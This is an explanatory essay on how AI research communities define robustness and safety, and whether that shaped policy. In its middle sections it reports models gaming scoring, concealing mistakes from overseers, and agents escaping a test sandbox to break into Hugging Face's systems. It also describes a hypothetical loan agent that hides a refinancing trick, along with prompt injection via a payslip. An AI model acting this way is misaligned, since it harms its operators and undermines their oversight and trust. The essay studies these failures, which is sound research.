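# How robustness, safety and explainability came to mean different things in AI research, and whether that shaped AI policy

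## The three communities, the three words and the question about policy

Researchers, companies and governments want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be robust, safe and explainable. In everyday terms, a robust system keeps working when conditions change, a safe one does not cause harm, and an explainable one lets people find out why it produced a given output. All three terms appear in research papers, technical standards and official guidelines on AI, but researchers from different fields use them for different problems.

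Three fields matter most for this history: research on the fairness and accountability of systems in use, adversarial machine learning, and alignment research. If the people who draft AI rules took one field's meaning of a word as its only meaning, the rules may miss failures that another field worries about. The failure most often at issue is a capable system that pursues the wrong goal. It is an open question whether the vocabulary had that effect.

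### Three research communities

The FAccT community takes its name from the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, founded in 2018. Its members study deployed systems that sort people, such as those used to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or parole. They publish mainly there and at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society that began in the same year. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the vocabulary of the 1,775 papers in both conferences' proceedings up to July 2025 with that of AI safety research. Disparity, injustice and lack of recourse appeared almost only in the conference papers, which suggests what this community counts as failure. A credit model can meet its specification exactly and still fail in this sense if it passes on the effects of past discrimination or leaves a refused applicant with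 no way to appeal.

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can make a model (the program that training produces) misbehave. An attacker may slightly change an input so that the model gets it wrong, and researchers call such an input an adversarial example. An attacker may also slip bad records into the data from which the model learns. Papers appear at general machine learning conferences, at computer security conferences and at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Researchers usually state what the attacker knows and may change, and the model fails if an attacker within those limits can make it misbehave. Accidental error rates matter much less, because even a mistake on one image in a million is serious if somebody can produce that image on demand.

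Studies that count papers often have no separate category for this field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, sorted 6,442 conference papers into ethics, safety and a mixed group, and treated robustness as a safety topic. *Whose Safety?* (2026) moves robustness into a class called reliability. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety research, it keeps only 27.3% in the safety class and moves 31.0% to reliability. A statistic about "safety researchers" may therefore include many people who defend image classifiers against attackers.

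Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its work appears as preprints and blog posts, often from AI companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to search the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to fill out a comparable set, which also includes a good deal of adversarial work. Alignment researchers tend to attribute failures to the objective function, the formula that scores the system in training. Roytburg and Miller say, roughly, that ethics researchers see a harmful system as the product of unequal social arrangements, whereas safety researchers look for an objective function that somebody specified wrongly. Such a failure can occur without an attacker, even in a system that is very good at what it does.

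### Goal-directed failure

A goal-directed failure is harm from a system that competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. "Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour in which the system keeps finding ways to bring about some result, including new ways when the old ones stop working. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, also defines the relevant abilities by what a system observably does, without assuming anything about whether it has experiences. Goal-directed failures differ from ordinary errors because they may do more damage as the system becomes more competent, whereas a model that misreads bank statements does less damage as it improves.

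Reward hacking is one form, in which the system scores well on the measured objective without doing what the measure stood for. In a well-known example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to keep collecting the same targets and never finished the course. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term in the same sense, for unintended solutions that earn a high reward. How often it happens depends heavily on the model. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests by the firm Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rate also depends on the definition. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts as cheating any step outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules, whether or not the step gains the model anything. The Decoder's *Every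 frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one round of AISI's tests did so.

In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal even though there may be nothing wrong with the measure. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate, but it had learned to reach that spot, which in training was the same as reaching the coin.

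Deception of overseers means behaviour that systematically gives false beliefs to the people or programs checking a system. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that, during training, aimed to conceal mistakes and hide mismatches between versions of a source. In another case, a model invented earnings data it could not find. The invented data could be the ordinary unreliability language models have always shown, but the concealment is harder to explain that way.

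The other forms might lead to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve this term for AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require abilities that can defeat oversight, a propensity to use them, and a deployment that gives the system access to things that matter. A wrong goal could produce that propensity, but so could a person's instruction to escape. The review concluded in February 2026 that models had shown the relevant abilities only in rudimentary form, in laboratory settings.

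Five months later, some of this behaviour appeared outside the laboratory, in an incident at OpenAI. The company was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to look for the answers. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's fuller account, lists attempts to cheat, which it classes as reward hacking, as a primary driver. Before the incident, none of the company's models had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves came from that set. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but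 they believed that the grader would also check their method, and many kept going for that reason. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

Nobody had attacked these models or told them to attack Hugging Face, so the case is a fairly clear example of a goal-directed failure. It was not loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because staff at both companies found the intrusion and stopped it. The case can also be read as a lapse in basic security, since OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, and Fried and Sabin note that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. That may well be true, but weak controls explain how the models got out, not why they tried.

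### A loan agent in three vocabularies

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to approve or refuse loan applications, set terms and offer customers new loans. The agent gets 1 point for each loan that the records show as repaid and loses 4 points for each default. If a customer repays with probability *p*, a loan is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*) points on average. This is positive when *p* is above 0.8, so the scoring so far encourages sensible, cautious lending.

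A loan to a customer with a 30% chance of repaying is worth 0.3 − 2.8 = −2.5 points, so the agent should refuse it. But the agent can also offer a second loan that pays off the first. The records then show the first loan as repaid, which earns 1 point, and the risk moves to the second. After three rounds, the agent has collected 3 points and still holds a loan worth −2.5, for a total of +0.5. The agent now gains points by lending to a customer who will probably never pay, and the bank loses money while its repayment figures look very good.

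A critic from each community could call this agent not robust, not safe or not explainable, and would typically have different things in mind.

| | FAccT community | Adversarial machine learning | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not robust | The agent's errors fell evenly across ethnic groups in the city where the bank tested it. In a new city it wrongly refuses far more people from one group. | An applicant rewords one line of the form, without changing any fact about their finances, and a refusal turns into an approval. | Every loan in training ran for one year. On ten-year loans the agent still aims at a clean first year, and skilfully sets terms that produce one. |
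| Not safe | The agent refuses people who would repay, because past lending discriminated against people like them, and they cannot appeal. | A fraudster hides instructions in an uploaded payslip, and the agent pays out money or reveals other customers' data. | The agent covers failing loans with new ones to keep its score up, and leaves the pattern out of its reports to the bank. |
| Not explainable | A refused applicant cannot learn which facts counted against them or what to change. | The agent's explanations do not help the bank to tell a crafted application from a genuine one, and may show a fraudster what to alter. | Engineers cannot tell from the network's internal workings whether it predicts repayment or looks for ways to get loans marked as repaid. |

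The cells describe typical usage, and many papers don't fit them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found recent FAccT and AIES work on jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to ignore its restrictions. They also found that both ethics and safety papers use post-hoc explanations, which explain a single output after the model has produced it. Safety papers on changed conditions also cover ordinary losses of accuracy that don't involve a wrong goal. The cell for explainability in adversarial work is probably the least settled, because explanations can be harmful as well as useful. *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities*, a 2020 review, notes that they can help a defender spot an adversarial input and can also help the attacker.

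Solving the problems in one column does not necessarily solve those in another, which matters for policy. The bank could equalise its error rates, give every refused applicant a reason and a right of appeal, and harden the agent against forged payslips, and the refinancing trick would still work. Conversely, an agent that did exactly what the bank wanted could still discriminate.

### How a definition comes to bind anyone

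A standard is a technical document, usually written by a committee, that defines terms and often how to test for them. A law imposes duties and penalties. A voluntary framework recommends practices that a company may adopt or ignore. Definitions pass from one to another. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately robust, but leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one of these European standards, a system that meets it is presumed to conform with the law. If such a standard defined robustness as resistance to altered inputs, the bank would test its agent on altered inputs, pass, and be presumed to meet the robustness requirement, even if the agent still used the refinancing trick. A voluntary framework is less binding, but a customer can write it into a contract and a court may treat following it as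 a sign of reasonable care. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management for general-purpose AI was still voluntary at the start of 2026, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements.

### Three claims, and other ways to explain the gap

The idea that vocabulary shaped policy combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the communities mean different things by the words, that policy documents leave out goal-directed failures, and that the difference in meaning caused the omission.

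To show that the meanings differ, one has to look at how each community uses the words in its papers as well as at formal definitions. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that many safety researchers would accept a definition as wide as preventing any harm from AI, but work with a narrower concept in practice. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, adopts a definition wide enough to suit everybody, under which a safe system avoids unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. The topics that authors place under a word often show more about what they mean by it than their definition does. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) describes a survey that treats robustness and interpretability as branches of alignment. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024), a list of requirements in line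 with the AI Act, treats safety and robustness as a branch of ethics, and names behaviour that adversaries can elicit as one of two main kinds of harm to guard against.

Testing the claim about omission requires reading and counting documents, not just searching for the word "alignment". The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in an incident monitor, attributes the lost files to misalignment but labels the case only "Safety" and "Privacy", so a broad heading can cover a failure it does not name. The result also depends on which documents one counts. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments initiated, has a section on loss of control but is not binding. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency statutes so far, which are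 binding, would not cover incidents like OpenAI's. That is one campaigner's reading, and a systematic survey of documents would be stronger evidence.

It is much harder to establish that the divide between the fields shaped policy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that it increasingly shapes which risks governments prioritise, and Roytburg and Miller write that policy frameworks increasingly mirror it. Both claims are plausible, but both works use data on research papers and their authors, not on laws or standards. Even if policy is split in a similar way to research, that does not show that one split caused the other. A social divide is also different from a confusion over words, since alignment researchers could have been absent from the drafting of a standard even if everyone had agreed on what "robust" meant.

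To show that the ambiguity of these words shaped policy, one would first have to show that the narrower meaning was established before the drafters adopted it. One would also need a record of that meaning affecting a decision, such as a committee striking out a passage on reward hacking because "robustness" already covered it. A note that the passage was out of scope, or that nobody could test for reward hacking, would suggest a different cause. Finally, one would need to compare policy documents that use the same ambiguous words. If some of them still deal with goal-directed failures, the ambiguity cannot have been enough to keep such failures out.

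Several other explanations would account for the same gap. The simplest is that drafters may have finished before anyone had seen such failures in systems that mattered. Much European regulation is also modelled on product-safety law, which requires a product to be safe for its intended purpose and does not obviously cover a product that pursues a purpose of its own. Standards also need tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that it remains difficult to say at what point a model is likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory measures. Governments or companies may have resisted duties that looked costly or speculative. Finally, the outcome may have depended on who sat on the committees, since people tend to write down the hazards they know. This explanation is hard to separate from the one about vocabulary, because a committee without alignment researchers would also have had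 nobody to point out that "robust" had another meaning.

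## What robustness meant in each community's papers

"Robust" had technical meanings in statistics and software engineering long before any of the three communities adopted it. In both fields, something is robust if it holds steady under disturbance, but the fields differ over what should hold steady and what counts as a disturbance. AI papers have continued to differ on the same two points.

### Older meanings in statistics and software engineering

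A statistical method is robust if its result changes little when the data depart slightly from the assumptions behind it. Suppose five measurements of a plank are 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 centimetres. The mean and the median are both 10. If a typing error turns the 11 into 111, the mean rises to 30 but the median stays at 10, so the median is robust to this error. Peter Huber developed this idea into a theory in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964). He assumed that most observations follow a bell curve while a small fraction may come from almost anywhere, and looked for the estimator that does best when that fraction is as damaging as possible.

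Software engineers used "robustness" with crashes in mind. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, defined it in its 1990 glossary of software terms as the degree to which a system works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. For example, a booking program that receives letters instead of a date should ask again. The program's specification has to define "correctly", so a payroll program can be robust even if its specification contains the wrong tax rate.

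### Small changes chosen by an attacker

In adversarial machine learning, the modern use of "robustness" comes largely from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, expected a good image classifier to be "robust to small perturbations of its input", because a tiny change to a photograph does not alter what it shows. They tested this by searching for the smallest change that would make a network give a wrong label of their choice. An exact search was too hard, but their approximate search succeeded for every image and network they studied. In one set of 64 photographs, the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, a difference people can hardly see.

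Szegedy and colleagues found that designed changes to images of handwritten digits harmed accuracy far more than random noise did. A classifier still got 51% right when the digits had so much random noise that people could hardly read them, but designed changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the images altered to fool one network also fooled others, at rates between 2% and 87% depending on the pair of networks.

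*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that many small changes to a model's inputs can add up to a large change in its output. For example, a model might multiply each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results to get a score. An attacker who can shift each input by at most 0.05 raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each shift adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the score, so together they add 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5. If the shifts had random directions, most would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.016.

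In general, the score moves by *ε* × *m* × *n*, where *ε* is the largest shift allowed to any input, *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of inputs. A photograph has many thousands of inputs, so an attacker can change the score a lot without visibly changing any pixel.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a neural network, though not a simple sum, behaves enough like one for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates whether raising each input would increase the network's error, then shifts every input by *ε* in whichever direction increases the error. With *ε* at 0.25, a network for reading digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong. After training on such images, a network of the same kind got 17.9% wrong. Training instead on images with random noise left the error rate between 86% and 91%.

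Defences of this sort protected against particular attacks, and nobody could be sure that a cleverer attack would not get through. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore began by stating what a network should withstand, and made that the objective of training:

minimise over *θ*:  E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

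Here *x* is an input, such as an image, and *y* is its correct label. The parameters *θ* are the numbers in the network that training adjusts. The attacker adds a change *δ* to the input, chosen from a set *S* of allowed changes. The loss *L* measures how wrong the network's answer is, and E is the average over pairs (*x*, *y*) drawn from the data distribution *D*. The term inside the brackets is the loss under the attacker's most harmful allowed change, and the designer picks the parameters that make the average of this loss as small as possible.

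In the example with 1,000 inputs, *S* contains every change that shifts no input by more than 0.05. If a score above zero means "approve", the attacker can turn an approval into a refusal when the score is below 0.5, but not when it is higher. Training for robustness means pushing the scores of correctly handled cases more than 0.5 away from zero.

Mądry and colleagues could not calculate the worst change exactly for a real network, so they approximated it by taking many small steps in the harmful direction and returning to *S* whenever a step went outside it. An ordinary digit reader's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a one-step attack, while their robust network kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried. On colour photographs, the robust network's accuracy under attack was only 45.8%. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network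 with ordinary training.

Mądry and colleagues trace the formula to Abraham Wald's work in statistics from 1939 onwards. Huber's theory also addresses the worst case, but it guards against a few observations that are badly wrong. The attacker in the image example alters every input very slightly, so there would be no outliers to ignore.

Since *S* is part of the definition, a network can be robust in this sense only with respect to a particular *S*. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a plain grey square, which no classifier could read. A buyer or regulator can therefore learn very little from a robustness figure unless they know *S* and know that it resembles what attackers would really do.

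### The objection that attackers rarely need small changes

Researchers soon disputed whether it does. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examined the attackers that defence papers assumed. Goodfellow was a co-author, so the criticism came partly from within the field. The review found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules. The attacker receives a random example, may change it only slightly, and wins if the model gets it wrong.

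Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example of a real system whose attackers would have to work under these rules. Pirates who stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch. Papers most often used the example of a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads, but an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since signs blow down in the wind. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a classifier that resists invisible changes if it reads ordinary signs less well.

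They also criticised the evidence for proposed defences, because later evaluations had shown that 18 of them were weaker than first reported. The usual measure counts how often one particular attack succeeds, so a defence can look good only because the attack was poor.

The criticism is persuasive about security but weaker against the mathematics, because the formula doesn't require *S* to contain only small changes. *S* could contain every disguise that would get past a guard, if somebody could describe that set precisely. Small numerical changes are much easier to describe, which probably explains much of their popularity. Gilmer and colleagues also accepted that some reasons to study them have nothing to do with attackers.

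Researchers still study the small-change problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example in essentially the same way as Szegedy and colleagues. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues define robustness more broadly, as reliable predictions under specified changes to the input, whether or not anyone intends harm. Yet most of the 28 free tools they found concentrate on evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters an input to a finished model. A company that tests robustness with ready-made software will therefore tend to measure resistance to these attacks, even if it has adopted a broader definition.

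### From robust AI to a narrower word in alignment research

Alignment researchers started with a much wider meaning. In January 2015, an open letter called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The accompanying document, published in 2016 as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divides robustness research into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Validity means making sure a system with those properties has no unwanted behaviour. Security keeps unauthorised people from manipulating the system, and control lets people correct it once it is running.

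The document sums up validity in the question "Did I build the right system?" In this sense, the payroll program is not robust because it uses the wrong tax rate, and the bank's loan agent is not robust because of its refinancing trick. Adversarial machine learning would address only part of what the document calls robustness, mainly the part under security.

A year later, robustness had a narrower meaning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning by Dario Amodei and five colleagues. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists the agenda's five problems as negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional change. Distributional change, which researchers usually call distribution shift, is a difference between the data or surroundings in training and those in use. Amodei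 and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that learns its methods in an office and may be dangerous on a factory floor. The agenda treated reward hacking as a separate problem, so a robot that games its score was no longer an example of poor robustness.

DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google, then drew the boundary in two ways within a year. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small test worlds with two scores: a reward that the agent can observe, and a hidden measure of what the designers want. The paper calls a problem one of specification if the two differ, and one of robustness if they agree but the agent still does badly. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, September 2018) announced a scheme by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini with three headings: specification, robustness and assurance.

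*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) explains specification, robustness and assurance using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. If the robot earns points for collecting dirt, and punctures its own bag to collect the same dirt again, it has a specification problem. If it breaks a vase because there were no vases in its training, it has a robustness problem. Assurance covers whether people can understand the robot and switch it off. In this scheme, specification includes any gap between the intended goal and the goal the robot's behaviour reveals. An agent that learns the wrong goal from a correct reward would therefore seem to have a robustness problem under the 2017 test and a specification problem under the 2018 one.

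By the early 2020s, some lists of unsolved problems separated robustness from alignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes one such list, a survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which has separate headings for robustness, alignment, monitoring and the safety of the wider system.

### "Objective robustness" and the CoinRun experiment

Other alignment researchers wanted robustness to keep covering systems that pursue the wrong goals, and divided it into two kinds. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed separate dimensions for ability and alignment, because a system in a new environment may keep or lose its abilities and, independently, its alignment with what people want. In 2020, Evan Hubinger called the loss of alignment in a new environment an "objective robustness failure."

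The first experiments on goal misgeneralization appeared in May 2021, in a paper titled *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The paper is now called *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), and it gives the fullest account of the coin-collecting agent. The agent plays CoinRun, a simple video game with automatically generated levels. It starts on the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

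When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still reached the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), found that an agent trained this way scored only 3.63% above a baseline, and that its skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

The agent kept its skills because monsters and obstacles had appeared in many arrangements across the levels, so it had to learn a general way of dealing with them. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent could not learn from the reward which of the two mattered, and "move right" was apparently easier to learn.

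Langosco and colleagues tested which goal the agent had learned by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving right. They also examined the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training. It assigned high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the agent had learned to move past it, so the two networks had learned different wrong goals from the same reward.

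Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and found that coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the training levels were enough to teach an agent to find coins anywhere.

An agent can fail at the same game for more ordinary reasons. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues show a version in which a change of contrast corrupts what the agent sees, and its abilities break down. The score is low in both cases, so they distinguish the two by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. The first is that the agent was pursuing some goal, though perhaps not the intended one, and the second is that it was following a fixed set of reactions with no goal behind them. If the reward is low and the path is more probable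 under the first explanation, the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

Langosco and colleagues tested the method on a small grid. They calculated a probability of more than 99.9% that a path leading reliably to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, compared with about 7% for a path that wandered at random. The method works on a grid because researchers can list every possible goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large and complex environments, so an inspector could not yet use it to test a commercial system.

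In 2022, Langosco and colleagues renamed the phenomenon "goal misgeneralization". They write that they took the term from Shah and colleagues to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and to avoid having two names for one phenomenon. In the abstract of their 2022 conference version, they still described it as an "out-of-distribution robustness failure", which they replaced with "generalization failure" in the later text.

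Neither of the reasons they gave was about adversarial examples or policy. When the work first appeared, they had said they were not fully satisfied with "objective robustness", but they preferred it to "inner misalignment" because many readers connected that phrase with a narrower idea, a network that carries out its own search for ways to meet a goal. They also hoped clearer terms would help them explain the problem to other machine learning researchers, who already knew about the usual kind of robustness failure. So at least some alignment researchers saw in 2021 that the shared word could mislead. Dropping it made their own papers clearer, but it also made people who searched later papers for "robustness" less likely to find the problem.

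### Groups, populations and valid tasks

The FAccT community writes about disparity more often than robustness, but it also asks for something similar to robustness, that a system keep working when it judges people its developers did not have in mind. At the community's first conference, in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented *Gender Shades*, which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

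An average can hide such a difference. Suppose the bank's loan agent judges 95% of applicants correctly in every ethnic group in the city where the bank tested it. In a new city, it still judges 95% of the majority correctly, but only 85% of a minority who make up a tenth of applicants. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 85% = 94%. A test that allows accuracy to fall by two percentage points would pass the agent as robust, even though its error rate for the minority has tripled, from 5% to 15%.

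Technical surveys tend to treat fairness as a related but separate field. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, reviewed 380 papers and judged the notion of robustness "ill-defined". They identified two main branches of research, one on attacks and the other on natural disturbances such as noise in poor light. The survey discusses fairness mainly as a property that may itself lack robustness, for example when a measure of fairness changes under disturbance, or that may suffer when engineers make a model more robust. Neither branch counts equal accuracy across groups as part of robustness.

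FAccT researchers also question whether a system's task makes sense. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, classifies the ways deployed systems fail. It lists robustness problems and adversarial attacks as separate kinds of failure after deployment, and puts impossible tasks in a different category. One impossible task is detecting criminals from their faces, because a face does not show whether someone is a criminal. A program that claims to do this would give worthless answers even if changes in lighting and adversarial attacks never affected them.

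This resembles the validity question in the 2015 priorities but goes further. Alignment researchers usually ask whether a system does what its designers intended, whereas FAccT researchers often ask whether that intention was sound and who had a say in it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) applies three of the five problems to real deployments and examines difficulties that the original definitions do not adequately cover. Those definitions classify an accident by where the technical design process went wrong, which makes it easy to overlook a project that was misconceived before design began.

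### Robustness of what, to what

Philosophers have tried to organize these meanings. Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote treat robustness as a relation between a target that should stay stable, a modifier that may disturb it, the range over which the modifier varies, and the amount of change in the target that is acceptable. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) reduce this to two questions for people who have to test systems under the EU's AI Act: robustness of what, and robustness to what?

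What a robust system must preserve, and what it must withstand, depend on its use. For a filter that chooses videos for children, Tamponi and colleagues would protect the share of approved videos that are harmless, even if the filter wrongly rejects some good ones. A shop that wants to catch thieves may tolerate false alarms. A self-driving car needs protection from attackers, while an epidemiologist's forecast of a virus's spread may not. Most of the meanings of robustness in the research papers differ on these two points.

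| Use of the word | Robustness of what? | Robustness to what? |
|---|---|---|
| Huber's statistics | An estimate | A small share of wild observations |
| The IEEE glossary | Correct operation, as specified | Invalid inputs and stressful conditions |
| Mądry and colleagues | The predicted label | The worst change in an allowed set |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Safe behaviour | Surroundings unlike those in training |
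| "Objective robustness" | The goal that the agent pursues | Surroundings unlike those in training |
| FAccT work on groups | Accuracy for each group | A different population |

The 2015 priorities only partly fit the idea of robustness as a working system's ability to withstand disturbances from outside. They also include freedom from mistakes in the system's requirements, and those mistakes are present from the start.

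Goal misgeneralisation fits the scheme, even if the definition leaves out the agent's goal and requires stable performance instead, as Tamponi and colleagues' does. The CoinRun agent collects far fewer coins after the coin is moved, and a performance test would show the drop, but only if the tester thought to move the coin. The agent would have done extremely well on another 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and also on levels with slightly altered pixels if it happened to be robust to those changes. A definition based on stable performance therefore covers this failure in principle, but detecting it depends on which disturbances are tested.

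Reward hacking is much harder to classify. Langosco and colleagues note that a system with a badly specified reward behaves in an unintended way but still scores highly, whereas an agent that misgeneralises its goal scores poorly. The bank's loan agent has a badly specified reward. If "performance" means its repayment record, the agent is very robust, and further training for robustness might only make the trick more reliable. To find the problem, a tester would have to compare the agent's behaviour with what the bank wanted, and could do so without introducing any disturbance.

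Apart from the 2015 priorities, most of the alignment papers separate reward hacking from robustness, either treating it as a specification problem or giving it its own heading. This limits what confusion over "robustness" could explain about policy. A drafter who knew only the adversarial meaning might well have missed goal misgeneralisation, which alignment researchers called a robustness failure until 2022. Even reading all the alignment papers, though, would have given that drafter little reason to class reward hacking as a robustness problem.

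## What safety meant in each community's papers

Researchers use "safety" even more loosely than "robustness." It is the obvious term to look under for reward hacking, but one of its newer meanings has very little to do with the goals a system pursues.

### Safety in engineering

Engineers usually call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes this as a dominant definition, especially in industry. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and harm mainly means damage to health, property or the environment.

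The international standard IEC 61508 applies this idea to electronic and programmable equipment. It calls the part of safety that depends on such equipment working correctly "functional safety". Suppose a worker leaves a hand under a factory press about once a year, and a light sensor that should stop the press fails one time in 1,000. The press will then crush a hand about once in 1,000 years. Whether that makes the press safe depends on how much risk people decide to accept, which differs between industries.

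Nancy Leveson, a pioneer in the field of system safety, warns against confusing safety with the reliability of a system's parts. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws seven lessons from her work, the first being that highly reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of aviation, where flying can be safe even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also stresses that an accident can happen when no component has failed. Leveson traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the twenty years before she wrote to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. In this view, safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who run it and the rules they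 follow.

A system-safety analysis starts from the losses people want to prevent and works back to hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss if conditions turned bad. For the bank's loan agent, one hazard would be a large stock of loans that look healthy in the records but that customers are unlikely to repay. The bank could then set a constraint, such as requiring staff to approve any loan that pays off another. Nobody has to decide whether the agent has malfunctioned, so the refinancing trick fits this old idea of safety much better than it fits robustness.

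The method depends on people foreseeing the hazard. An agent that searches for points may find a way around the constraint, perhaps by stretching repayment periods until the defaults fall outside the records. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini write in *What Is AI Safety?* that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous agents. That claim seems too strong for the loan agent. It is more plausible for a system that deceives the people monitoring it, because the analysis relies on feedback about what the system is doing, and that feedback would be false.

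### From superintelligence to accidents

When alignment researchers wrote about safety, by contrast, their central worry was that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* finds this warning in a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which influenced the early field, argued that a system whose objectives don't fully capture ours will probably have incentives that conflict catastrophically with our objectives. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety".

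In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* moved the discussion from superintelligence to accidents. An accident, in its definition, happens when a designer has some objective or task in mind, and the system deployed for that task produces harmful and unexpected results. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong:

- The designer may have written down the wrong objective, as in reward hacking.
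- The designer may know the right objective but find it too expensive to check often.
- The objective may be right, but the system may learn badly from poor data, or do damage while trying things out.

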